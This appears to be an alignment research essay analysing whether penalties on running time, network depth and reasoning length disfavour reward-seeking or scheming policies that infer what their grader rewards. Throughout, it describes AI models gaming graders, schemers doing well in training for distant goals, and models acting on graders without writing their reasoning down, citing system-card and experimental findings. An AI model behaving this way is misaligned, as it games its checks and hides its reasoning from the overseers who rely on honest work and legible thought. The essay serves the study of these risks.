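An intent-follower and a reward-seeker go through nearly the same steps. For the averaging function, an intent-follower might reason that the user wants to keep the signature because other code calls the function. The results also go to a dashboard with some quiet hours, so it might infer that the user wants an empty list to give a blank instead of a crash. The reward-seeker would make the same two choices based on what the hidden tests probably check, and it would pick an empty value because the project's other functions return one in such cases. Both use the same evidence, and neither chain of reasoning is obviously longer.

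A reward-seeker may need an extra step when the grader is hard to see. Whoever wrote the hidden tests presumably worked from what users want, so the agent may have to infer the user's wishes and then guess which of them the tests cover. But if it can read the tests, it may need less time than an intent-follower, which still has to ask whether passing them is what the user wants.

Højmark and colleagues found a case of intent inference in a preliminary experiment. They trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it further on invented documents in which European law favored list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and it wrote list comprehensions. This shows that a policy aimed at a developer's preferences can infer them through several steps, but it is not evidence about what ordinary training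 produces, because the researchers built this policy deliberately.

A similar point came up in the 2022 debate about speed priors, in an example about a customer-service chatbot that is rewarded for positive interactions. One version of the chatbot has the goal "do whatever humans seem to want". It infers that humans want cordial service and provides it. The other version has the goal of making paperclips. It reasons that it can't make many now but might later, so it should do well in its current environment. It then has to work out that doing well means doing what its overseers want, and finally that they want cordial service.

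A reader of a 2022 comparison of program length and running time thought that a capable deceptive program would spend almost no additional time working out what its environment rewards. The author replied that if this inference is so easy, an honest program can also do it at runtime and save the space for storing the answer. In the author's example, either both chatbots can store "humans want cordial service" or neither can, so finding it out makes no difference to the comparison between them. The paperclip-maker still needs extra time for the reasoning that comes before this step.

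A reward-seeking chatbot would skip that earlier reasoning. It would see that something rates its conversations, predict that cordial replies rate well, and write one. Its chain of reasoning is about as long as the intent-follower's, so the argument against the paperclip-maker barely applies to it. Another reader of the ledger showed the same limit with an agent trained to keep diamonds safe, which learns that people judge its work through cameras and fools the cameras when it can. The ledger's author agreed that the argument did not apply to this agent.

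In a separate discussion, a commenter made the same criticism of an argument that training favors deceptive models. On that argument, a deceptive model can learn its training objective at runtime, while an honest model has to acquire a pointer to that objective gradually through updates to its weights. If learning at runtime is easier, the deceptive model learns the objective first. The commenter accepted that it is probably easier but saw no reason why only deceptive models could do it. An honest model could have the goal "learn the objective at runtime and follow that". The commenter's one reservation was that a model seems unlikely to acquire such a goal early in training.

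The runtime reply therefore counts against reward-seeking much more when the alternative is stored heuristics than when it is intent-following. A penalty on running time steep enough to eliminate the reward-seeker would probably also count against the intent-follower, which is the policy developers presumably want. Everyday use of chat models also suggests that this kind of inference can survive training. They carry out instructions for tasks that no one wrote rules for, and they could hardly do so without working out what the user wants. However, the reward-seeker may have more to guess than the intent-follower, because users state much of what they want in their messages, while graders are usually hidden.

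According to the ledger, storing human values in a fixed encoding may also be more efficient than working out the relevant ones each time, if environments vary enough to call for different values. The reader in the chatbot exchange disagreed, because a program that already needs a procedure for understanding its environment can use that procedure to find the values too. For the coding agent, the answer depends on how often the same requirement recurs.

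### The caching dilemma

A reward-seeker that stores its conclusions saves time but uses some of the space that its short goal saved. Carlsmith raises a second problem in a footnote on schemers. Once the stored conclusion "do well in training" produces good behavior, gradient descent might fix it in place and remove the goal that led to it. The same could happen to a reward-seeker that stores what its grader rewards.

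Storing facts about graders makes the reward-seeker longer, but this problem is mild because the facts can save many steps. In the earlier invented example, the reward-seeker was about 18,000 bits shorter than its rival and took 5,000 more steps, so it lost under any linear penalty above 3.6 bits per step. If it stores 100 facts about graders, at 20 bits each, and these replace 3,500 of the 5,000 extra steps, it is 16,000 bits shorter and 1,500 steps slower than its rival, and it loses only above about 10.7 bits per step.

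Storing everything would be a mistake. With 1,000 such facts, plus 2,000 bits for the pointer to reward and the inference routine, the reward-seeker would be longer than the agent with 1,000 heuristics and no faster. The best policy stores some facts and derives the others. Suppose a linear penalty of λ bits per step applies to the average running time across episodes. If a fact takes b bits to store and s steps to derive, and the policy needs it in a fraction f of episodes, storing it pays when

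b < λ × f × s.

With λ = 1, b = 20 and s = 200, the policy should store any fact it needs in more than a tenth of its episodes. "Tests try the empty list" might matter in half of them, and deriving it each time would add 100 bits to the penalty, so storing it for 20 is better. A fact about how tests of calendar software treat the change to daylight saving time might matter in one episode in a thousand, so deriving it adds only 0.2 bits. At these rates, the pointer and the inference routine, which take 2,000 bits to store, reduce the total penalty once they replace more than about 100 rare rules. Under a cap on running time, frequency doesn't matter, and the policy only has to store enough to finish its slowest repository within the limit.

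The problem of the vanishing goal is more serious, and it depends on what the policy stores. A stored belief about the grader, such as "tests try the empty list," leads to action only when combined with a goal, whereas the policy can follow a stored rule such as "handle the empty list" without one. Storing the rule also saves more time, because the policy no longer has to work out what the belief implies. Pressure to reduce running time therefore favors storing rules, and a reward-seeker that replaces enough of its beliefs with rules becomes an agent with task heuristics.

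Whether the goal of getting reward survives depends on the training tasks. If stored rules cover all of them, the goal no longer affects the reward, and later updates may overwrite it. If training keeps presenting graders that the rules don't cover, the goal and the inference routine continue to help the model earn reward. A schemer's distant goal is more at risk of being overwritten, because once the schemer has stored "do well in training", the distant goal may no longer affect the reward in any training episode, however unfamiliar the grader is.

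*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a small test of how o3 models respond to hints about reward. In a comment under it, one researcher bets that a model that began to seek reward for the sake of power beyond the episode could later rely heavily on reward-seeking as a heuristic, since it doesn't need to think about power in most contexts. The researcher doesn't claim that the desire for power would disappear. Storing conclusions could make a schemer's reasoning look like a reward-seeker's, and a reward-seeker's look like a set of task rules, while some of the original goal remains.

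Caching therefore probably turns the reward-seeker into a mixture that uses stored rules on familiar tasks and still infers the grader on unfamiliar ones. Each new rule moves the policy closer to what *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls a kludge, a set of motives that pursues a tailored collection of proxies for success in training, such as hardcoding test cases and flattering the user. So limited running time may reduce how often a policy reasons about its grader without removing its ability or inclination to do so.

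### Facts about reward models in the weights

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) stored facts about a grader in models' weights, and the models worked out what to do with them. They used synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on invented articles, papers and textbooks that present some claim as true. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, this gave the models beliefs about what reward models prefer, and the models then behaved accordingly.

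A policy that consisted only of task heuristics would have no use for facts such as "reward models prefer answers of this kind", because its rules never refer to reward models. The result therefore suggests that the models combined the new facts with a more general tendency to give reward models what they prefer. Of the five steps, the models had stored the prediction of what the grader checks, but they still had to derive an answer that fit it. This form of reward-seeking takes little computation, because the models don't have to infer anything about the grader during the episode.

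Other explanations are possible. A model might be an intent-follower that acts on the reward model's preferences because it takes them as evidence of what people want. Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and designed their own experiments so that the grader rewards the opposite of what another party wants. If the documents show AI systems acting on the facts, a model might also imitate those systems. To prevent this, Højmark and colleagues described only what graders reward, not how models respond.

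Their work also shows that storing a fact does not guarantee its use. In early experiments, their models reliably reported the implanted beliefs when asked directly, but often failed to bring them up on other tasks. Recall remained low in some environments even after the researchers changed the training recipe to make the beliefs more prominent. Unlike a heuristic such as "if the function accepts a list, handle the empty list", a belief about graders has no built-in cue, so a reward-seeker has to retrieve it at the right moment. This takes some running time even when the inference is already finished.

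### Habit and planning in animals

Neuroscientists and psychologists have studied a similar choice between storing responses and computing them when needed. In reinforcement learning, a "model-free" method stores an estimate of how much reward each action leads to. A "model-based" method stores a model of the environment and uses it to work out the consequences of an action. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* describes a trade-off in which looking up stored values takes little computation but is inflexible, while planning requires a computationally demanding search but can adapt quickly when the environment changes. Kool et al. (2018) consider it inevitable that planning takes more time and resources.

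Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain how experimenters tell whether a rat is planning or using stored values. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then enter a food magazine to get a pellet. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness, and test whether the rats still press the lever. No food arrives during the test, so the rats cannot learn anything new from it. A rat that plans should press less, because it expects food it no longer wants. A rat that uses stored values should keep pressing as before, because those values contain no information about which food the lever produces.

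After moderate training, rats press a lever less once the food it delivers has lost its value, but after extensive training with one lever and one food, they keep pressing. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, still press less for the devalued food even after extensive training. Extensive training also doesn't produce a habit when rats can perform two actions for two different foods.

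Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever system is more certain about the value of an action. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because one observation immediately changes the estimates for every action that leads to it. This gives planning an advantage early in training. But each step of a search adds some error, while looking up a stored value adds almost none. With enough training, the stored value becomes more reliable for an action several steps from the food. In a task with two actions and two foods, a rat's experience is spread more thinly, so planning keeps its advantage.

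In this account, accuracy decides between the systems. Time enters the choice directly in the model of Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), from *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. An animal that stops to plan could have used the time to collect food. The model compares this loss with the expected benefit of knowing an action's exact value, and it plans only if

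VPI(a) > R × τ,

where VPI(a) is the value of perfect information about action a, R is the average reward per unit of time, and τ is the time it takes to plan.

Perfect information is valuable only if it could change the choice. Suppose an animal's stored estimates are 0.8 for one lever and 0.5 for another, and the 0.5 is the average of two equally likely values, 0.9 and 0.1. Learning the second lever's true value has a 50% chance of revealing an improvement of 0.1, so it is worth 0.05 on average. If planning takes two seconds, it is worthwhile when the animal could otherwise earn 0.02 per second, since it forgoes only 0.04, but not at 0.05 per second, when it forgoes 0.1.

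Keramati and colleagues simulated the lever experiment with 40 or 240 training trials. After 40 trials, the simulated animal was still planning, and it changed its behavior as soon as the food lost its value. In the 240-trial training, the animal stopped planning after about 100 trials, so it kept pressing at first. No food arrived during the test, so the average reward fell and time became less valuable. The gap between the stored values also narrowed. Eventually planning was worth the time again, and the animal changed its behavior.

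A reward-seeker could combine stored rules with inference, relying on the rules until their predictions became doubtful or the stakes rose, and then working out what the grader rewards. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* found signs of similar flexibility in people. Participants had only 600 milliseconds to respond in a task where a learned sequence of actions sometimes agreed with their goal and sometimes conflicted with it. In one of the study's models, at least half of them still adjusted the habit's influence to the situation instead of relying on habit alone.

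The comparison with animals has limits. Keramati and colleagues assume that planning gives perfect information, while a policy may predict its grader wrongly, so their rule would overstate the benefit of grader inference. Delay also affects reward differently. A rat that hesitates gets less food per hour, whereas a coding agent that writes another thousand words of reasoning earns the same reward for the episode, unless it reaches a cap or incurs a length penalty. Longer episodes do mean that developers can run fewer of them with the same amount of compute, but gradient descent doesn't by itself penalize the policy for this.

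*Goals and Habits in the Brain* discusses how the planning system could train the habit system without taking control of behavior. Planning could supply examples or speed up the habit system's learning until the stored values lead to the actions that planning would have chosen. This is an example of amortization, which means doing a computation once and using the result many times. Reinforcement learning could amortize grader inference in a similar way. Each time a policy reasons its way to a rewarded edit, the update may also strengthen a direct connection from the repository's features to the edit, until the policy no longer needs the reasoning.

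Højmark and colleagues found that on some tasks, o3 became more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader during training. This account alone would predict the opposite, since rats become less sensitive to the value of the food as training goes on. The animal research suggests a possible reason for the difference. Rats keep planning when the task is more complex, and *Goals and Habits in the Brain* suggests that constantly changing mazes may have the same effect. Reinforcement learning on many different repositories is more like the changing mazes than like one lever and one kind of food, so the conditions under which animals form habits may be rare in the training of a general coding agent.

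## What network depth and capacity allow within a single forward pass

If training on varied tasks keeps a policy inferring what its grader rewards, the policy can do this in written reasoning or inside the network, between reading its input and choosing the next token. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers, and the number of layers limits how much they can work out internally.

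### Spare layers and missing layers

A transformer represents each input token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each list, and a feedforward step then updates each list separately. Each layer works on the output of the layer below it, so the layers have to run in order. After the top layer, the network assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens.

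The number of layers fixes the serial depth of a forward pass. A standard 100-layer transformer runs all 100 layers whether it is producing a closing bracket or the line of code that the hidden tests depend on.

Of the penalties on running time, limited depth is the closest to a cap. Suppose the coding agent's network has 100 layers, and the agent needs a chain of 60 to choose an edit to the averaging function and 25 more to infer what the hidden tests expect for an empty list. The total of 85 fits, and the inference adds no running time because all 100 layers run anyway. If the inference takes 50 layers instead, the chain needs 110, and the agent has to produce a token before the chain is complete. It can then fall back on a stored heuristic, or write out some of its reasoning and continue in the next forward pass.

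The agent doesn't have to repeat the inference at every token, because attention lets later tokens use what the network computed at earlier ones. If, while reading the bug report, the network works out that the tests probably expect an empty value, it can retrieve this result while writing the fix. But a result that first appears in layer 40 is available to later tokens only from layer 41 upward. Spreading an inference over many tokens therefore can't make the chain longer than 100 layers, unless the policy writes down an intermediate result.

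### Doing both at once

Adding 60 and 50 assumes that the agent finishes working out what the grader rewards before it starts on the edit. But much of the work on the edit doesn't depend on the grader. The agent has to understand the function and find the bug whatever the tests check, and it can do this in the same layers where it predicts the tests.

Let L be the number of layers, d_g the depth of grader inference, d_1 the depth of the task work that doesn't need its result, and d_2 the depth of the task work that does. If the agent does everything in sequence, it needs

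d_g + d_1 + d_2 ≤ L.

If it runs grader inference beside the first part of the task, it needs only

max(d_g, d_1) + d_2 ≤ L.

With d_g = 50, d_1 = 45 and d_2 = 15, the task takes 60 layers without any grader inference. Running the inference in sequence with the task raises the total to 110, which exceeds the depth limit. Running it in parallel raises the total to only 65, and the five extra layers would otherwise go unused.

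Grader inference that runs in parallel with the task takes up width, which is the amount of computation a layer can do at once. The attention and feedforward units it occupies aren't available for the task at that moment. This lowers reward only if the task needed those units.

Stored heuristics also use depth and width. The network has to recognize that a function accepts a list before a rule about empty lists can affect the code. It can check thousands of such rules in parallel, so depth hardly grows with the number of rules. A reward-seeker's steps are harder to run in parallel, because what a grader checks depends on what kind of grader it is. The network could still predict both what unit tests would check and what a reward model would favor in parallel, then use a later layer to select the prediction that matches the more likely grader. This saves depth but takes more width.

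### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith tried to quantify the tradeoff between extra reasoning and a simpler goal. He imagined a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input. A schemer needs at least ten steps to conclude from its distant goal that it should do well in training, and it can't start pursuing reward until then. Ten steps out of 10,000 is about 0.1% of the compute it could have used to earn reward.

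Carlsmith compares this with the parameters that a simpler goal saves. He assumes that pointing to a concept such as honesty takes at most one million parameters in a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001% of the network. The share of compute lost is 1,000 times larger than the share of parameters saved. He finds it strange to expect the smaller share to matter more, and concludes that the schemer's extra reasoning probably matters more than the simplicity of its goal.

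He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy", and some of its assumptions favor the schemer. He notes in a footnote that GPT-4 supposedly has about 120 layers. At ten steps per layer, such a network would perform 1,200 steps, and the same deduction would take 0.8% of them.

The main difficulty for the runtime reply is that a reward-seeker never makes this deduction, because it starts from reward. Everything a schemer then does to earn reward, including grader inference, falls within the remaining 9,990 steps. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how long grader inference takes. If it took 250 steps and had to come first, it would use 2.5% of the steps in Carlsmith's network and 21% of those in a 120-layer one. The other side of the comparison would also change, because the alternative to the reward-seeker stores a collection of rules, not just a different pointer.

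Another problem is that comparing percentages of two different resources works only if losing 0.1% of the compute hurts the network as much as losing 0.1% of the parameters. Under Levin's Kt, a 0.1% slowdown adds about 0.0014 bits. A million parameters can store roughly two million bits, so the simpler goal wins easily under that measure. Under a linear penalty, Carlsmith's conclusion holds only if each step adds more than 200,000 bits. He invites readers who know more about the tradeoff between parameters and serial steps to attempt a more rigorous version.

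Runtime computation can be roughly converted into parameters because a transformer's parameters are spread over its layers. Each layer of Carlsmith's network holds about a billion. If the ten-step deduction takes over a whole layer, the task loses the use of a billion parameters in that pass, while the simpler goal saves only a million, so his factor of 1,000 still holds. But if the deduction runs beside the task work and uses a thousandth of the layer's width, it occupies a million parameters, the same number the simpler goal saves. The comparison therefore depends on how much of a layer the extra reasoning fills.

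Carlsmith himself raises the possibility of parallel reasoning, which he credits to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He also reports Hubinger's point that a model with some form of memory wouldn't have to decide again in every forward pass. Carlsmith's worry that cached conclusions take up space applies to such a memory too, though he allows that an external memory might be different. The coding agent's context is external in this sense, since conclusions kept there take up no parameters.

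Even a correct comparison might not predict what training does, because differences of 0.1% and 0.0001% may both be too small to affect the outcome. Carlsmith suspects that developers' other choices could easily matter more, such as how much room they give a model for written reasoning or how early they stop training.

Suppose the coding agent fixes 60% of its repositories, and time spent on extra reasoning lowers this rate by 0.05 percentage points. If you compared agents with and without the extra reasoning by running them, you would need about two million episodes from each before the difference was as large as one standard error. Gradient descent doesn't compare finished policies like this, and a weak but steady pressure can add up over many updates. But a reply that relies on differences this small holds only if the training run is long and has little slack.

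### How much room heuristics take up

We can estimate how much space the shorter goal saves from measurements of how much a network can store. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an older finding by Allen-Zhu and Li that transformers trained on synthetic facts store about 2 bits per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity with random data, which has no patterns, so a model can reproduce it only by storing it. They trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters on datasets of increasing size. The amount stored rose with dataset size and then leveled off, at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models in the GPT family.

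Later measurements differ. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels on another family of transformers and found that they stored about 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studied adapters, small sets of added weights that developers train while leaving the rest of a model unchanged. An adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, stored 2 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound, because the training was short and the measure excludes sequences the adapter had only partly learned.

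The table applies three of these rates to 10,000 heuristics. The smallest heuristic size is 20 bits, as in the simple rules from the earlier examples, and the larger sizes allow for rules with many exceptions.

| Size of one heuristic | Parameters at 0.78 bits each | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 3.6 bits each | Share of a trillion-parameter model, at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 256,000 | 100,000 | 56,000 | 0.00001% |
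| 1,000 bits | 12.8 million | 5 million | 2.8 million | 0.0005% |
| 10,000 bits | 128 million | 50 million | 28 million | 0.005% |

The calculation overestimates the size of the store by treating the rules as independent and assuming that the network knew none of them before reinforcement learning. The estimate could also be too low for two reasons. The experiments measured how well networks memorize data, but a heuristic also needs circuits that detect its condition and carry out its action. They also used far smaller models than the trillion-parameter one in the table. Even if the figures were too low by a factor of 100, the middle row would come to only 0.05% of the model.

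A large model has plenty of room for heuristics, so training would favor a reward-seeker only slightly for the space it saves. This supports the runtime objection to reward-seeking, since even a small penalty on the computation needed to work out what the grader rewards could outweigh that advantage. However, if this computation fits into spare layers and units, there may be no penalty.

Morris and colleagues also found that models memorize until their capacity is full, and only then begin to generalize. By analogy, a policy might store separate rules until it runs out of room, then replace them with a general goal. A large pretrained model has probably filled its capacity already, because it was trained on far more text than it can store. New heuristics would then have to displace other knowledge, but 5 million parameters' worth is a small loss for a trillion-parameter model.

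Space matters more when developers train only an adapter. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with 10 million parameters holds 20 million bits. Ten thousand heuristics of 1,000 bits each would fill half of it, and the same number at 10,000 bits each would not fit. Højmark and colleagues used an adapter to give their models beliefs about graders, so an adapter can hold such beliefs.

Learning the rules may be harder than storing them. The reward from a pass/fail episode carries at most one bit of information, so a policy that learned 10,000 rules of 1,000 bits each from reward alone would need at least 10 million episodes. In practice, pretraining supplies much of this information, both to this policy and to the reward-seeker. But the limit on how much information reward provides still gives the short goal an advantage, even if the network has room for all the rules.

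### Chaining facts without writing

Researchers study how much a model can infer in one forward pass by asking it questions that require several facts. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains a certain national park, a model has to identify the country and then recall its capital. The country is the "bridge" between the two facts, or hops. In latent multi-hop reasoning, the model has to find the bridge internally and answer from what it learned in training. According to *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025), general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often do this in ordinary conversations.

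Grader inference has a similar structure. The coding agent infers the kind of grader from the repository, then what that grader checks, then what edit to make. If it does this without writing the steps out, it has to chain three hops.

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) found good evidence that a model can chain two reasoning steps. The researchers gave Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, lists of paired items and had it complete the last pair. The items in each pair were connected through a linking item that never appeared in the text. The model needed more examples than it did for one-step puzzles, but it reached high accuracy with 20. Its internal activity suggested that it first represented the linking item, then used it to find the answer.

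Longer chains are less reliable. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tested questions with two, three and four hops and examined cases in which a model answers every single-hop question correctly but gets the combined question wrong. It also questions the view that a network completes the first hop in its lower layers and the next hop in higher ones. If hops don't line up with layers this way, we can't convert a number of hops into a number of layers, and figures such as "25 layers for grader inference" are only illustrations.

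*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that these failures occur when the second hop falls outside the training distribution, even though the models know both facts. Models generalize reliably when the second hop stays within that distribution. As a remedy, the paper proposes a looped architecture, which runs the same layers repeatedly so that representations at different depths match. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) states a related limit in its title.

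For a reward-seeker, the second hop would be a belief about its grader, such as "tests for calendar software check the change to daylight saving time". The policy can probably use this belief within a single pass if training has often required it as an intermediate step, but if the policy has only read the fact, it may know it and still fail to use it. Silent grader inference should then work best on familiar graders, for which stored rules would also do well. On unfamiliar graders, where inference is most useful, the policy would have to write out its reasoning.

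The studies tested factual questions and puzzles rather than predictions about graders, so this conclusion rests on an analogy. Gemma-2-27B is also much less capable than the leading models of 2026, and better models may chain more hops. However, the failures in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* seem to come from where facts are accessible in the network, and extra layers alone might not fix that.

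Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often don't learn that B is A. One critic of Carlsmith's report argued that a network that can't make this inference could hardly get from an arbitrary goal to the specific actions that training rewards. The critic expected developers to find training methods that avoid the problem, but took it as a sign that silent reasoning is weak compared with a model's other abilities. However, the failure concerns facts that a model has to recall from its weights. A coding agent has the repository in its context, so it can draw many of its conclusions about the tests from text it has just read.

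### A bias toward shallow circuits

The same critic argued that networks favor short chains of computation even when longer ones would fit. If both coding agents earn the same reward, the runtime reply depends on a criterion other than reward, and this preference for short chains would be one.

The argument starts from how many parameter settings produce a given computation. Every computation a network performs constrains some of its parameters. Suppose two solutions to a problem constrain equally many parameters, but one is a single circuit of depth n and the other is two independent circuits of depth n/2. The parts of the long circuit have to stay in order, but the two shorter circuits can sit at various depths relative to each other, so more parameter settings produce the parallel solution. Training that starts from random parameters is therefore more likely to find it.

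We can estimate the size of this effect in a simple case by comparing one serial circuit of 20 steps with two parallel circuits of ten steps each, in a 100-layer network where each step of a circuit is in a different layer. If the steps of a circuit must occupy adjacent layers, the serial circuit has 81 possible positions and the parallel pair has 91 × 91, or 8,281. The ratio is about 100, or 6.7 bits. In a transformer, information can also pass through a layer unchanged, so a circuit can skip layers. If the steps can occupy any layers in order, the parallel pair has about 560,000 times as many possible positions as the serial circuit, or 19 bits.

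Nineteen bits is about the size of one simple heuristic, so by this count a preference for shallow circuits could hardly determine whether training produces a reward-seeker or a store of 10,000 rules. The preference would add up if a policy contained many deep circuits, and gradient descent's path through parameter space might favor shallow circuits more strongly than the count implies.

As evidence, the critic cited *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, by Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016). They studied image classifiers in which, as in transformers, each layer adds its output to a running total instead of replacing it. Information can therefore take many routes through the network, most of which skip some layers. In a 110-layer network, most of the training signal came from routes that passed through only 10 to 34 layers.

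This supports the idea that training acts mainly on short paths, but grader inference might not need a long one. A chain of two or three hops could fit into 34 layers. Image classifiers also differ from language models, which have to combine facts in sequence to answer even two-hop questions. The argument also assumes that a shallow circuit and a deep one can both solve the problem. If the correct edit depends on a long chain of inferences, no shallow circuit can produce it, and the network gets the reward only if it develops a deep one.

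The critic gave two more general reasons to expect shallow circuits. Each step of reasoning can go wrong, so a chain with fewer steps fails less often. If each hypothesis takes little computation to try, a network can also explore more of them at once with the same total computation. Both reasons favor heuristics over grader inference on familiar tasks.

The critic's way of counting also changes what makes a policy simple. If simplicity means few constraints on the parameters, a short goal doesn't make a policy simple, because the circuits that work out what to do also constrain parameters. A defender of the opposing view answered that a model that doesn't work out what training rewards has to store a specification of it, which also takes up room. The comparison of the two coding agents already counts both the reward-seeker's inference routine and its rival's store of rules.

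### Grader awareness in Claude's activations

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes a first attempt to find signs of grader inference inside a model during training. The researchers sampled tens of thousands of episodes from throughout reinforcement learning. In each episode, they recorded the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, at 50 random tokens of the model's own text. A tool called a natural language autoencoder translated each activation into a short English description, and a Claude model judged whether the description reflected reasoning about a grader.

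In around 5% of the episodes, they found that the model was aware of a grader, though the prompt had not mentioned one and the model never put this awareness into words. In a separate search, they found that in 0.5% of all sampled episodes, including some whose prompts did refer to grading, the model seemed to adapt its behavior to game the grader instead of meeting the intended objective.

Anthropic thinks the 5% figure could be too low because the researchers checked only a few tokens per episode, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. The autoencoder can produce made-up content, and the rate is an average over training that may not describe the finished model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, adds that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

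These results suggest that a policy can do at least some grader inference without writing about it. The autoencoder read activations from the middle layers, and information within a forward pass moves only from earlier layers to later ones. The network must therefore have formed these representations in roughly the first half of its layers, leaving the rest to act on them. But noticing that a grader exists is the easiest step of grader inference, so the results provide little evidence about how many layers a network needs to work out what an unfamiliar grader rewards.

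Some behavioral evidence also suggests silent inference. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote reasoning about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model acted on the grader without writing about it. It may have inferred what to do within its forward passes, or it may have followed a habit learned in training.

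Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model released in June, divides coding environments by how easily a policy can exploit a grader that is itself a model. Awareness of graders was much more common in the high-risk environments, and awareness that seemed exploitative occurred almost only there. In these environments, it also increased during training. The researchers checked the autoencoder's results with linear probes, which measure how closely an activation matches a direction associated with being graded. The probes gave higher readings on the transcripts the autoencoder had flagged.

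To find out whether these representations affect behavior, the researchers weakened them using a technique called steering. They computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt such as "The Assistant is writing code:" and on versions adding that the Assistant was in training and would be graded. They then used this difference to suppress the representation of a grader while the model worked on high-risk coding tasks. They kept the suppression weak enough to leave the quality of the model's output nearly intact.

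The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. Its behavioral reward also fell, most sharply when the researchers suppressed a representation of using a style that exploits a model judge. They saw changes mainly in how the model presented its work, and little change in the content of its solutions.

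Anthropic ran these analyses on a different version of the model from the one it released, and warns that results for the released model could differ significantly. The representations also don't explain all of the behavior. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became rarer and reward fell, but the model's awareness of graders declined only modestly.

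The growth of grader awareness during training matters most for the runtime reply. We would expect grader awareness to become rarer if representing the grader lowered reward by taking up layers or units, or if gradient descent were strongly biased against it for other reasons. Instead, it became more common where model-based graders were easiest to exploit, so the computation it required in those environments was too small a disadvantage for training to remove it.

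The fall in reward under steering is weaker evidence about runtime computation. It shows that the trained model relied on its representation of the grader, but not that this was the least computationally demanding way to earn the reward. Another policy might have stored "flag minor decisions as judgment calls" as a heuristic and earned the same reward without representing a grader. Suppressing a representation also breaks whatever depends on it, whereas a network trained without it could have used the same layers and units for other things.

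A better test would measure whether suppressing inference about the grader improves the rest of the work. If that inference takes capacity away from finding the bug, suppressing it should raise the number of hidden tests the code passes on the hardest repositories. Anthropic reported how steering affected the three habits and behavioral reward, but did not quantify other effects, such as the change in hidden tests passed.

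## What it costs to reason about the grader in words

A network that cannot finish working out what its grader rewards within one forward pass can continue in its chain of thought, so the number of layers no longer limits how long the inference can be. Continuing uses tokens, and how much each token counts against the network depends on how developers set up the training.

### How written tokens add depth

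Each token a model writes becomes part of the input to its next forward pass, so a conclusion that took 50 layers to reach can be available from the first layer of the next pass. In the earlier example of a 100-layer network, inferring what the hidden tests require took 50 layers and choosing the edit took another 60, too many to run in sequence in one pass. If the agent writes "the tests probably require an empty value", later passes can read that sentence from the first layer and use 60 layers to choose the edit.

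A computation that needs d layers in sequence takes at least d/L forward passes, rounded up, in a network with L layers. A 5,000-layer computation therefore takes at least 50 passes in a 100-layer network, and so at least 50 tokens. The real number is higher because one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 can convey at most 17 bits. A detailed intermediate result takes several tokens, and ordinary prose uses many more for grammar.

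### What a token costs

A written thought about the grader can lower reward in a few ways.

Every model has a context limit, a maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and developers often set a lower cap for training. Suppose the cap is 100,000 tokens, and in one repository out of 200 the fix alone takes between 99,500 and 100,000. An agent that adds 500 tokens of reasoning about the grader to every run will fail on those repositories, which lowers its success rate by at most half a percentage point.

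Grader inference can also leave fewer tokens for the task. If the agent always reasons up to its cap, using 500 tokens to think about the tests leaves 500 fewer for finding the bug, and the agent loses whatever those last 500 would have added. If they would have raised the success rate from 60% to 60.4%, the inference has to be worth more than the 0.4 percentage points lost. An agent that normally stops well short of its cap can reason about the grader without taking tokens from the task.

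Explicit length penalties come closest to the linear penalty that the runtime reply needs. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published one in its January 2025 technical report on the Kimi k1.5 model. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training compares their lengths. For an attempt of n tokens, the formula first computes

b = 0.5 − (n − n_min) / (n_max − n_min),

where n_min and n_max are the lengths of the shortest and longest attempts. A correct attempt receives b, which runs from 0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. An incorrect attempt receives b only if it is negative, and otherwise zero, so the model can't earn a bonus with a short wrong answer. Training multiplies the result by a weight and adds it to the ordinary reward.

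Moonshot found that the penalty could slow learning early in training, so it phased the penalty in. It later ran a separate phase of reinforcement learning, with the penalty and a much lower cap on length, to produce a model with shorter reasoning. That model solved 60.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with an average of 3,272 tokens per answer. Moonshot's long-reasoning model solved 77.5%. Developers can therefore make reasoning much shorter if they accept a lower score, though this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the cap.

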